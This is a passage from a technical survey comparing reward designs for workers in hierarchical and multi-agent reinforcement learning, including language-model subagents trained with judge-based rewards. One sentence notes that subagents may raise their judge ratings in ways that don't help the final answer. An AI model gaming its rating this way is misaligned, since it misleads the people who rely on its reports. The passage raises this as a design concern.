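| Hafner and colleagues | 20 visual control tasks | 0 and 1; 0.5 and 1 after scaling | Task return | Goal-only worker solved many; mixed worker matched Dreamer and beat it on some |
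| Hafner and colleagues | 55 Atari games | 0 and 1; 0.5 and 1 after scaling | Median human-normalised score | Goal-only worker learned many games; mixed worker beat Dreamer |
| Manenti and Iannelli | Minigrid Four Rooms | 0 and 1; ζ and 1, with several positive ζ | Speed of convergence | Mixed worker converged faster; no claim about the final policy |

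## Can the worker's reward reflect the task without handing over the raw reward?

A fixed mix of rewards gives the worker the same bonus for every order, sensible or not. Later designs tie the worker's reward to the state in which the subtask ends, to the manager's estimates, or to how well the system already performs. All of them still give the worker some of the task reward, but each changes how much and in what form.

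### A bonus for stopping in the right place

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the worker keep the task reward during its subtask and add a value for the state in which it stops:

worker's return = task reward until it stops + stopping value

The stopping value starts from the system's estimate of the exit value, a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number that describes the state, such as 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, and its weight is the amount it adds to the estimate. Each subtask has its own feature, and the system replaces that feature's current weight with a bonus weight, set to one of the highest values the weight has had.

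Suppose being at the door currently adds 0.2 to the estimate and holding a key adds 3. With a bonus weight of 5 for the door, a worker that stops there receives 8 if it has the key and 5 if it doesn't. Ignoring discounting, it therefore fetches the key on the way whenever the detour reduces its reward by less than 3. A worker rewarded only for reaching the door would leave the key behind.

Sutton and colleagues don't use the unaltered exit value, because every subtask would be much the same as the whole task and solving it would add little. The high bonus weight lets the worker practise for the times when reaching the feature is valuable, and it determines how much task reward the worker will give up to get there.

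They tested the effect of this weight on a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway square. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 for reaching the goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a field of squares, and each step into it carries a penalty of 1. The best route goes round the field and has a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. The worker's subtask was to reach the hallway. With a bonus weight of 1, its best route also goes round the field and has a return of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895.

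| Bonus weight | What the worker learned | Planning with this worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the penalties; in the second room, heads more for the goal than for the hallway | Fastest at first, slower later |
| 1 | Avoids the penalties; in the second room, goes to the hallway or the goal, depending on where it is | Fast |
| 10 | Behaves partly like the worker at 1 and partly like the worker at 100 | Still fast |
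| 100 | Takes the shortest path to the hallway, through the penalties | Slow |

The discount factor explains the two larger extremes. Arriving one step sooner raises the discounted bonus by about 0.9% of the bonus weight. At a weight of 1, even arriving immediately would gain only about 0.1, so no shortcut makes up for a penalty of 1. At a weight of 100, each step saved adds about 0.9, so a shortcut raises the worker's return if it saves slightly more than one step for each penalised square. The worker then acts almost as it would under reward hiding, even though it still receives the full task reward.

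### Do these workers help a planner?

The manager in this system is a planner with a model of each worker policy. Each model predicts the reward collected while the policy runs and the state where it ends. The planner uses these predictions, along with models of single moves, to calculate the value of every state. Sutton and colleagues measured how much calculation the planner needed to estimate the starting square's value correctly.

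In the two-room grid, the planner needed much less calculation with the reward-respecting worker than with single moves alone, but more with a worker that took the shortest path to the hallway. One reason for the increase may be that every extra policy adds a prediction to check at each state, although the reward-respecting worker added one too. The other is that the shortest path ran through the penalties, so it was rarely part of a good plan. All the planners eventually found the best route, so the choice of worker reward affected only how quickly they found it.

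This experiment shows the benefit of counting the task reward during the subtask, but not of adding a learned exit value. When the worker learned its policy, the estimates of later task reward were still at their initial value of 0, so the stopping value was the bonus weight at the hallway and 0 elsewhere.

A second experiment used four rooms, where each move went in the intended direction two times out of three. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting workers, one for each of the four hallways. Shortest-path workers came next, followed by eigenoptions, whose reward depends on how the squares connect, not on the task. Options from option-critic came last, even though they train on the task reward alone. The planner that used only single moves started slowly but ended with a slightly higher value estimate than the others. Sutton and colleagues doubt that this lead means much, because several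 of the estimates exceeded the highest possible value.

Option-critic's result is weak evidence against rewarding workers only for the task. Its policies learned to reach the goal consistently, but the planner updates states at random, including many that those policies rarely visit and where they are poorly trained. Sutton and colleagues also blame the lack of a separate stopping value for each option. Without one, the system rarely learned four distinct and useful options, and some options looked random across most of the grid.

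### A reward made from the manager's estimates

Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, need no chosen features or bonus weights. Their manager picks one of six skills, and the worker carries it out for k steps. The system then calculates how much better things went than the manager had forecast, which is an estimate of the advantage of its choice, and divides the result equally among the steps:

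worker reward per step = (task reward over the k steps + γ × manager's estimate at the end − manager's estimate at the start) ÷ k

Suppose k is 10, γ is 0.99 and the manager's value estimate for the starting state is 4. If the worker collects no task reward but ends in a state with an estimated value of 6, the advantage is 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, and each of the ten steps earns 0.194. If the final state's estimated value is 3, each step earns −0.103. A stumble earns the same as a good stride in the same ten steps, so the worker needs many attempts to learn which movements helped.

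Li and colleagues prove that training the worker on this reward raises the task return of the two levels together. The manager's intermediate estimates cancel when the worker's rewards are added up over the whole task, as the potentials do in reward shaping. Ignoring discounting, suppose the estimates are 4 at the start and 6 halfway, and the task then ends with a reward of 10. The worker earns 6 − 4 = 2 for the first half and 10 − 6 = 4 for the second. The total of 6 is the task return minus the estimate at the start. The worker can't change that estimate, so it can raise its own return only by raising the task return.

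The proof assumes that training a level never makes that level's own objective worse and that only one level changes at a time. In practice, Li and colleagues train both levels together on the same data. In one of their mazes, training them together reached the same final success rate about twice as fast as alternating between them.

The proof also needs discount factors close to 1 and a k that isn't too large, so that both levels discount later rewards at a similar rate. Li and colleagues regard these conditions as typical, but their own settings fit them poorly, so their experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Both levels had a discount factor of 0.99, which applies to each decision for the manager and to each step for the worker. In the tasks with a four-legged robot, k fell from 100 to 10 during training. A reward one decision later therefore kept 99% of its value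 for the manager, but only 37% for the worker at first and 90% at the end. In a task with a swimming robot, k never fell below 500, and such a reward kept less than 1% of its value for the worker.

### When the manager's estimate is wrong

The difference in discounting matters most when the manager misjudges a state. Suppose the manager's estimate at the start is 4, and a skill can bring the robot to place A or place B. Place A leads to a task reward of 10 during the next decision, but the manager values it at 1. Place B leads to a reward of 5, and the manager values it correctly. The table ignores the manager's own discounting.

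| Destination | Reward for this decision | Reward for the next | Worker's return at k = 100 | Worker's return at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 4 = −3 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| B | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 10, the worker's return includes most of the later correction, so the worker learns to go to A despite the manager's error. At k = 100, the worker learns to go to B. The manager then gets little data about A and may never correct its estimate. The manager's mistakes therefore affect the worker most early in training, when k is largest and the estimates are least accurate.

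If the manager has never found a task reward, its estimates may be equally low everywhere, and the worker's reward would be close to 0 whatever it does. A worker under reward hiding would still have plenty to learn from at this stage. Li and colleagues address the lack of useful reward by training the skills beforehand with a separate method that makes them differ from one another. They say the starting skills dramatically influence performance.

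### Results with simulated robots

Li and colleagues compared their system with a flat learner and with a hierarchy that had the same pre-trained skills but kept them frozen. They ran each method five times in the MuJoCo physics simulator. A four-legged robot had two tasks, reaching a goal in a maze and gathering food while avoiding bombs. A swimming robot had to reach a goal in a maze of the same shape. Their system learned faster than the frozen hierarchy and performed better by the end of training on all three tasks. With the swimmer, it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. The flat learner almost never solved either maze.

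These results show that adapting the skills helps, but they don't show that the advantage is the right reward for adapting them, because Li and colleagues didn't train the same skills on the plain task reward for comparison. They also tried HIRO in the four-legged robot's maze, where it did no better than the flat learner. But they had removed the robot's coordinates, which HIRO's distance reward depends on.

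Later work uses the manager's estimates in several ways. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a hierarchy with many workers. It bases each lower level's reward on the advantage calculated at the level above, and offers a proof that this keeps the levels aligned. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses the manager's advantage to learn when a skill should stop, while the worker learns from feedback at each step. *HiPER* (2026), which trains language-model agents, gives the worker something close to the exit value. At the last step of a subgoal, the worker's learning signal includes the manager's estimate for the state where the next subgoal begins.

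### Changing the weight during training

Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2020), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, kept the raw task reward but changed its share as the system improved. Three simulated players form a team in a simplified ball game. Every ten steps, each player's manager picks one of four or eight numbered skills, and the worker acts on it. The numbers have no meaning at first. A separate network, the decoder, watches each ten-step stretch of play and guesses which skill the manager picked. The worker's skill reward is the probability that the decoder gives to the right answer:

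worker reward = w × team reward + (1 − w) × skill reward

The weight w starts at 1, so the worker initially learns only from the team reward. Every 100 training games, the team plays 20 evaluation games. Whenever it wins more than 70% of them, w falls by 0.01, reaching its minimum of 0.6 after 40 successful evaluations. As w falls from 1 to 0.6, the subgoal weight α rises from 0 to about 0.67.

Suppose the manager orders a skill that has come to mean defending, but the worker could attack instead. Attacking has an expected team reward of 0.3, and the decoder has a 0.2 probability of recognising the ordered skill. Defending has an expected team reward of 0 and a recognition probability of 0.9. At w = 1, the worker attacks, because 0.3 is more than 0. At w = 0.6, it defends, because attacking is worth 0.26 and defending 0.36. The worker's preference switches at w = 0.7, after 30 successful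 evaluations.

Yang and colleagues start with the team reward because easily recognised behaviour can be useless in a team game. Their workers learn to play, then learn to make their play match the skill numbers. This order suits a game with frequent rewards, such as 0.1 for winning the ball. In a task where the untrained system never succeeds, w, the weight on the team reward, would stay at 1 and the workers would never receive the skill reward.

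*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shifts the balance in the opposite direction. The reward for distinct skills dominates at first, and the task reward gains influence during training. This is closer to the schedule the door example suggests, where a high subgoal weight early on helps the system find the distant reward. Another approach, which Klissarov and colleagues attribute to Zahavy and others, treats the balance as a constrained optimisation problem. The designer sets a threshold for one objective, and training raises that objective's weight while the objective is below the threshold.

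### What the team games tested

A version whose worker received no team reward did worse than the full system and the two flat learners. This supports including the team reward but is little evidence about whether to change its weight, because Yang and colleagues didn't test a fixed w between 0 and 1. Manenti and Iannelli compared several fixed weights, but they did so in a grid world and didn't test a changing weight.

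In tests of the schedule, over three runs each, the system learned more steadily with a higher win-rate threshold and did better with smaller reductions in w. Yang and colleagues attribute this to gentler changes, which give the worker time to adapt, and to fewer reductions triggered by a lucky evaluation. But both settings also keep w near 1 for longer, so the worker may instead have benefited from more team reward.

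It is also unclear how far w fell in the main runs. With their usual teammates, the final teams won 46% of their games, well below the 70% threshold. A team of that strength would win 15 or more of 20 games in less than 1% of evaluations. Unless the teams won more often earlier in training, w can't have fallen far.

The skills nevertheless became distinct. In one four-skill team, one skill took the most shots at goal, another concentrated on stealing the ball, and a third scored the most goals. The final win rate was within the margin of error of the two flat learners' win rates. A version with hand-written rewards for scoring and stealing beat them all, so the learned skills could still be improved.

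### Reuse on a new task

Li and colleagues tested whether a worker trained on its manager's advantage could be reused on other tasks by moving trained policies to a mirrored maze and a spiral maze. Transferring the worker alone made learning much faster than starting from scratch, and transferring both levels gave an even better start. Their worker observes only the robot's own joints, so it can't learn where the walls or the goal are. It learned to walk forwards and turn right, which is useful in many mazes. Hiding information from the worker provides some of the reusability that Dayan and Hinton expected from a system that also hid the reward. However, the new mazes were similar to the old one, and a worker that saw more of the maze might have transferred less well.

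A reward-respecting worker depends on where the rewards and penalties lie. If the penalised field in the two-room grid moved, the worker would have to learn a new route. If only the goal moved within the second room, the route to the hallway would still be good, and the planner would only have to recalculate the hallway's value. Sutton and colleagues designed the method for this kind of change, but they kept the task fixed in their experiments.

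Yang and colleagues changed the teammates instead of the task, replacing one or two members of the team with scripted players. The team won 49% of its games with one replacement and 52% with two, about as many as before. For the better of the two flat learners, the win rate fell from 55% to 48% with one replacement and 45% with two. The team also kept its win rate when the experimenters ordered one player to use only one defensive or attacking skill.

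All these rewards depend on the system finding some task reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) argues that such methods have nothing to learn from where rewards are sparse. Its system, Wayfarer, learns options from a description of the environment that contains no reward information. The task reward affects the options only indirectly, because the network that chooses among them determines what experience they learn from.

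### Following an order that leads nowhere

The door example shows how each worker treats a bad order. Suppose the manager orders the worker to the door, there is nothing behind it, and the coin is worth 1. When the reward of 10 is behind the door, the door's exit value at a discount factor of 0.99 is 5.47, so a designer might choose 5.47 as the bonus weight. For the advantage-based worker, the table omits the manager's estimate at the start, because it is the same for both choices, and also omits any further discounting. For the changing weight, going to the door earns a skill reward of 1 and taking the coin earns none.

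| Worker's reward | Door | Coin | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting, bonus weight 5.47 | 5.47 | 1 | Door |
| Reward-respecting, bonus weight 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Coin |
| Manager's advantage, manager wrongly expects 5.47, return ends at the door | 5.47 | 1 | Door |
| Same, but the return includes the next decision | 0 | 1 | Coin |
| Changing weight at its minimum, w = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Coin |

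The reward-respecting worker with the high bonus weight goes to the door even if the system currently estimates that the door is worthless, because the bonus weight has replaced that estimate in the worker's reward. The planner must correct the mistake, since it has the current estimate and can choose another policy. This works well if the planner learns that the door is worthless before the worker sets off, but a worker that finds out on the way has no incentive to turn back.

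The advantage-based worker acts on the manager's estimates and gets no reward for following an order. If the manager correctly estimated that the door had no value but sent the worker there anyway to explore, the worker would still get more reward by taking the coin. Feudal networks and HIRO can use exploratory orders because they reward workers for following them.

*ARISE* (2026), a system for language-model reasoning, gives a bonus for using a selected skill only when the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 without the skill and 2 with it, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose the model would solve a problem 70% of the time without the skill and 40% of the time with it. The expected reward is 0.7 without the skill and 0.8 with it, so the model uses the skill even though this makes a correct answer less likely. If the skill lowered the success rate to 30%, its expected reward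 would be 0.6 and the model would not use it. With an unconditional bonus of 1, the model would use the skill in both cases. The conditional bonus encourages the use of a harmful skill only if the model keeps more than half its unaided chance of success.

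## Does sharing the task reward still help when many workers produce one result?

In most of the systems discussed so far, one worker acts at a time, so the task reward that arrives during a subtask is largely due to that worker. In a team, several workers act at once or pass their work to a manager that combines it, and the task reward depends only on the combined result. For example, all three players in Yang and colleagues' ball game received the same team reward. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each worker contributed to a shared reward.

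### One reward for sixteen workers

Suppose the task reward is the sum of N contributions, one from each worker, which vary independently and each have a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up, so the sum has a variance of N and a standard deviation of √N. The covariance between the sum and one worker's contribution is 1, because the other contributions are unrelated to it. This gives

correlation between the task reward and one worker's contribution = 1/√N

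The correlation between a worker's own contribution and its reward is 0.5 for four workers and 0.25 for sixteen. In a team of sixteen, a worker's contribution therefore accounts for 1/16 of the variation in its reward.

On average, the shared reward still favours the right actions, so a worker can learn from it given enough trials. But the noise around that average has a standard deviation of 4 in a team of sixteen, compared with 1 for a worker on its own. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the worker needs sixteen times as many trials to measure the effect of an action equally well. The other workers are also learning during those trials, so the older results come from a team whose behaviour has since changed.

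A subgoal reward for each worker makes the signal clearer. If the manager's orders are useful, so that each worker's subgoal reward equals its contribution, a mixed reward with a subgoal weight of α has

correlation with the worker's contribution = (1 + α) ÷ √((1 + α)² + N − 1)

For sixteen workers, this is 0.46 at α = 1 and 0.90 at α = 7. For 64 workers, reaching 0.90 takes an α of about 15. A designer who wants an equally clear signal in a larger team must raise α roughly in proportion to √N, but the worker will then also follow bad orders that do more harm.

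### Two criteria for a worker's reward

Around 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed two criteria for a worker's reward in such teams. The first, factoredness, is that whatever raises the worker's reward should also raise the team's. The second, learnability, is that the reward should respond strongly to the worker's own actions compared with everyone else's, so that the worker can detect its own effect.

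The table applies both criteria to a team of sixteen. The middle column is for useful orders, as above. The last column is for a harmful order and shows the largest team loss a worker would accept to earn a subgoal reward of 1.

| Worker's reward | Correlation with own contribution | Loss to the team it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.25 | none |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 0.46 | up to 1 |
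| Mixed, α = 7 | 0.90 | up to 7 |
| Subgoal reward only | 1 | any |
| Difference reward | 1 | none |

A worker's difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer popularized, is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that worker. In the example, the other fifteen contributions cancel out. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the worker did, so any action that raises the worker's difference reward raises the task reward by the same amount.

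The difference reward is hard to compute because the designer has to find out what would have happened without the worker. This takes a simulator, a good model of the team, or a separate run for each worker with that worker left out. The difference reward can also be zero for work the team needed. If two workers find the same document, removing either one doesn't change the result, so neither gets any reward for finding it.

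Whether separate rewards are safe depends on how the task divides. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare training one language model on a whole response with training several specialised models on parts of it. If the reward for each part depends on that part alone, the hardest part largely determines how much training data the specialised models need. If it also depends on the earlier parts, the difficulties add up and the advantage of dividing the work shrinks. Treating dependent parts as independent can still save data, but the saving has to outweigh the harm from the mismatch between the separate rewards and the real one. Dependence between parts also brings back the problem of the exit value, because a worker rewarded only for its own part gets no reward for making the next part easier.

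### A manager with several workers

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extends Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding to a manager with several workers that act at the same time. In the paper's main task, an agent called the speaker can see which coloured landmark each of the other agents, the listeners, should go to, but it can't move. The listeners can move and see the landmarks but don't know which one is their target. In the usual version, every agent's reward depends on how far the listeners are from their targets. In the feudal version, the speaker is the manager, and only it receives that reward. Each message it sends to a listener names a landmark, and the listener's reward is minus its distance from that landmark, even if it is the wrong one.

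Ahilan and Dayan compared this with two methods that share the task reward. In DDPG, each agent learns from its own observations. In MADDPG, each agent also has a value estimator that receives every agent's observations and actions during training. The table gives the reward per listener after 100,000 training episodes, usually averaged over ten runs. Values closer to 0 are better. The last column gives the score of an agent that always goes to the middle of the landmarks.

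| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With six landmarks, the feudal team loses about 2 points when the number of listeners rises from one to ten, while MADDPG loses about 13. The credit problem could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the methods. MADDPG was already far behind with one listener and 12 landmarks, where there are no other listeners to confuse the credit. Under a shared reward, the speaker and listener have to invent a meaning for each message, whereas Ahilan and Dayan fixed the meanings for the feudal team in advance. MADDPG's value estimators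 also have more inputs as the team grows.

Hiding the task reward brought no benefit in the easiest settings. With one listener and three or six landmarks, MADDPG scored slightly higher than the feudal method, and with three landmarks it converged in less than half as many episodes. The feudal team of ten listeners had not converged when training ended. The feudal method also depended on the manager holding each order for several steps. An untrained manager names a different landmark at almost every step, so the worker has no time to reach any of them. Ahilan and Dayan therefore made the manager repeat each message for 8 steps, in episodes of 25 steps. Without repetition, the feudal team did only about as well as MADDPG in the task with 12 landmarks, and repeating messages didn't help MADDPG.

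In a second task, three listeners had to cover three target landmarks, ignore three decoys, and avoid bumping into each other. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and MADDPG and DDPG had over four times as many collisions as the feudal team. The task reward was only partly hidden from the feudal listeners, because those in a collision received its penalty directly. Under MADDPG and DDPG, all the agents shared that penalty. A collision is easy to trace to the workers involved, so penalizing them satisfies Wolpert and Tumer's requirement that a worker can detect its own effect. The experiment therefore supports giving each worker the part of the task reward it caused at least as much as it supports hiding the task reward.

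These experiments compare workers that receive only a subgoal reward with workers that receive only the task reward, apart from the collision penalty. No listener earns a reward both for reaching the landmark the speaker named and for the team's success, so the experiments can't show whether a mixed reward would have scaled as well.

Ahilan and Dayan also use a small game to show that a manager can help with coordination, which is a separate problem from credit assignment. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Both ways of differing are equally good, so the players have to agree on who chooses A and who chooses B. If one player is the manager and rewards the other, the worker, only for choosing A, the worker always chooses A and the manager can safely choose B.

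With a mixed reward and an α below 1, the worker would correct a manager that mistakenly chose A as well, just as it took the coin when the door led nowhere. But the team could then settle into a habit where the manager orders A, chooses A itself and relies on the worker to disobey.

### Adding the task reward at every level

*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* keeps the task reward at every level of a hierarchy with many workers. In its robot tasks, each worker controls one body part, sub-managers direct groups of parts such as a leg, and a top manager directs the whole robot. The stated reason for adding the task reward is that intermediate levels can settle on poor behaviour if they learn only from the subgoal reward.

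An ablation with a two-legged walking robot removed the subgoal reward from the lower levels, leaving them with only the task reward. Over four runs of each version, the full system had the highest average return, and the reduced versions were more likely to get stuck in poor gaits, such as jumping instead of walking. This supports adding a subgoal reward to the task reward. The ablation doesn't test the stated reason for sharing the task reward, because that would require a version with only the subgoal reward.

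The design also avoids much of the credit problem. All the workers share one policy, and the evolutionary algorithm that trains it tries many versions and favours those with the highest total reward, so it doesn't need to divide the credit for a good stride among the joints. The other levels still add noise because their policies change at the same time, so a hierarchy with three levels behaves more like a team of three than a team with one member per joint.

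### Language-model subagents

Many systems built on large language models now have a main agent that receives a question, divides the research into subtasks and writes a brief for each. Subagents search the web and return reports, which the main agent uses to write an answer. The main agent is the manager, the subagents are the workers, and each brief is a subgoal. The task reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct.

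Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the system attempt each question several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely and everything in the failed ones less likely. If subagents inherit this advantage, training reinforces a misleading report whenever the main agent still answers correctly, and discourages a careful one whenever the main agent ignores it and answers incorrectly.

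Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, use a mixed reward to reduce this problem. Their method, M-GRPO, trains separate models for the main agent and the subagent. A report in an invalid format earns nothing. Any other report earns

subagent reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × correctness of the main agent's answer + 0.5 × judge's rating

where the format term is 1 for a valid report and the judge is another language model that rates how well the subagent carried out its subtask. The main agent's own reward is 0.1 for format and 0.9 for correctness. Treating the judge's rating as the subgoal reward gives a subgoal weight α of 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25.

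The outcome still strongly affects the reward at these weights. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a poor report rated 0.2 earns 0.6 when the main agent's answer is correct, while an excellent report rated 0.9 earns 0.55 when the answer is wrong. A report from an attempt with a wrong answer earns more than one from an attempt with a correct answer only if its rating is over 0.8 higher. Within a single attempt, however, all the subagent's reports share the same correctness term, so only the judge's rating distinguishes good reports from bad ones.

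Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial. Too much weight on the outcome makes training noisy, because a subagent can do well and still lose reward when the main agent fails elsewhere. Relying too heavily on the rating can lead subagents to improve their ratings in ways that don't help the final answer. Wolpert and Tumer's criteria describe both dangers. However, the ablations don't vary the weights, so they don't test whether the balance is crucial.

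The ablations test whether to train the subagent at all. After an initial stage on easy questions, which mainly taught the required format, Hong and colleagues compared training both models with training only the main agent. Training both gave higher rewards during training and better results on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. A single agent that did all the work earned the lowest rewards, though it trained on half as many processors. These results support training the subagent with this mixed reward, but they don't show whether the shared outcome or the judge's rating was responsible for the improvement.

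One attempt may call the subagent twice and another ten times. Hong and colleagues randomly copy or drop subagent runs so that each attempt contributes eight, which keeps attempts with many subtasks from dominating the training. In another ablation, this method did better than an earlier implementation without the adjustment. But the earlier implementation also trained on data from older policies, so the benefit may come from the fresher data.

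### Filtering the shared reward

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a judge, but only to determine which subagents inherit the team's advantage. The judge's rating isn't added to the reward. The main agent always receives the full advantage, which depends only on whether its final answer is correct. For each subagent's report, the judge receives the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the search results behind it, but not the main agent's answer or whether that answer was right. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and any helpful or harmful label with a confidence below 0.8 becomes neutral.

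Applied to the example with one successful attempt in four, the rule gives the following advantages, before a further scaling step.

| Judge's label | In the successful attempt | In a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

The filter changes the advantage in only two cases. It removes the penalty for a helpful report when the team fails and the credit for a harmful report when the team succeeds. Neutral reports keep the ordinary shared signal, and the judge labeled about 60% of reports neutral both before and after training.

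The judge can only withhold credit or blame. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is 0, so the subagent learns nothing even from an excellent report. Under M-GRPO, differences in the judge's ratings would still provide a signal. Wu and colleagues' design therefore keeps the weakness of a sparse task reward, but it doesn't reward a subagent for a high rating when the team's answer is wrong.

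The label also rewards usefulness to the principal, whether or not the subagent followed its brief. The judge is instructed to assess whether a report helps to establish the correct answer or rules out a plausible wrong one. A subagent that faithfully investigates an irrelevant question therefore gets a neutral label, while one that departs from its brief and finds decisive evidence could get a helpful one. The system enforces the brief through a separate check at run time, which sends a report back for revision if it doesn't cover what the main agent asked for.

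The scaling step limits how much the subagents influence training. It multiplies their advantages by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, then divides the result by the number of subagents in the attempt that still have a nonzero advantage. With five such subagents and a weight of 0.2, each receives 4% of the team's advantage. Without the division, attempts with more subagents would affect the shared model more strongly.

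### What the filter changed

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of training the same starting model, which had already been trained on examples of delegation. They tested each version on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The path length in the table counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel batch, so it measures how long the research takes.

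| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both, shared advantage | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both, filtered advantage | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Training the subagents on the unfiltered team result made their reports worse. The share of helpful reports fell by about 6 percentage points, and harmful ones became slightly more common. This is to be expected, because the unfiltered result rewards misleading reports in successful attempts and penalises good ones in failed attempts. With the filter, both rates improved, but the same judge guided the training and measured the improvement.

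Accuracy is a fairer test, but the evidence from it is weaker. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the difference between two accuracy scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points if their errors are independent. The filter beats the shared advantage by 2.49 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, and beats the starting model by only 0.99 points. The rise on the validation set is larger, at 6.78 points between the first and last recorded checkpoints, but Wu and colleagues also used that set to choose which checkpoint to test.

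The filter had a clearer effect on the amount of searching. The final path was 24.5% shorter with the filter than with the shared advantage, although the reward doesn't favour speed. However, the filtered run also had more training available, with 60 recorded updates compared with 34. At update 30, both versions answered about 55% of their training questions correctly, but the filtered version's path was 41.5% shorter. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports save the main agent from repeating searches, though they didn't measure this directly. Later in the filtered run, the path grew again without a lasting gain in accuracy.

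The filter also needs the correct answer to each training question. This takes no extra work when the task reward already depends on a known answer. For open-ended research, the method would need a different judge because nobody has written the correct answer in advance.

### Leaving the subagents untrained

A designer can avoid assigning credit to subagents by not training them. According to Wu and colleagues, Moonshot AI took this approach with its model Kimi K2.5, training the main agent while keeping the subagents fixed. The main agent then receives the whole task reward and has to learn what the subagents can do and write briefs accordingly. Because the subagents are fixed, the main agent also doesn't have to adjust to changes in their behavior.

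The drawback is that the subagents never learn to search better or to write reports the main agent can use. Wu and colleagues point out another problem when one model plays both roles. If the developers later use the newly trained model for the subagents too, the main agent has to work with subagents it never trained with.

Freezing the subagents wasn't the best option in either experiment, but the results differ on the alternative. Hong and colleagues' frozen subagents did worse than subagents trained on a mixed reward. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, training all the agents on the shared advantage did not clearly improve accuracy over training only the main agent. Training the subagents clearly beat freezing them only when their learning signal included some assessment of their own work.

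### Rewarding a planner for its searches

In a related experiment, *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) divide an agent into a planner, which decides which searches and calculations to run, and a summariser, which writes the answer. They train the planner without rewarding it for the final answer. The planner isn't strictly a worker, because it receives the user's question directly rather than a subgoal from a manager. But the planner and the summariser produce one result together, so rewarding the planner for the answer raises the same credit problem in a team of two.

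Another language model repeatedly checks whether the planner has made all the tool calls the question needs, and the planner's reward is the share of checks it passes. Repeated calls and errors reduce the reward, and an invalid format earns −1. An untrained model then writes the answer. The comparison system is a single model that does both jobs and learns from a score for its final answer.

On 855 factual questions in Chinese that required tools, the system with a separate planner answered 51.6% correctly using an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.2% for the single model. The two systems had different rewards, but the single model also had to learn to write answers. After learning from examples alone, before reinforcement learning, the planner's system already led by 44.4% to 41.4%. Reinforcement learning then added 7.2 points for the planner's system and 3.8 for the single model,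 so a little over half of the final lead appeared at the stage where the rewards differed. Some of that gain may also be due to the planner's narrower job.

The planner's reward was also easier to judge accurately. Li, Hu and Wang had people label 925 sets of tool calls and the resulting answers as correct or incorrect. The check for complete tool use matched these labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the usual final-answer score. When the principal can't verify answers reliably, the task reward is noisy even before a team divides the credit for it. In that case, a reward for a worker's own part may reflect the principal's aim better than the official score.

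## How can one tell whether a worker follows its subgoals, and when should it?

Most comparisons of worker rewards use the score for the whole task, which can't show whether a worker follows its manager. If the reward of 10 is behind the door and the manager orders the worker to go there, an obedient worker collects it, but so does one that ignores every order and has learned the way by itself. The two behave differently only when the manager orders something else.

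The task score is better evidence that a worker follows its subgoals when the worker never receives the task reward, as in the purely feudal version of feudal networks. A worker with a mixed reward may not need the subgoals, so the designer has to test directly whether it follows them.

### Tests of following

The simplest test is to hold one subgoal fixed for a whole episode, record what the worker does, and repeat this with other subgoals. If the worker behaves the same way under every subgoal, it isn't using them. If its behaviour changes, the experimenter still has to check whether the behaviour matches each subgoal, because a subgoal can influence a worker that doesn't follow it.

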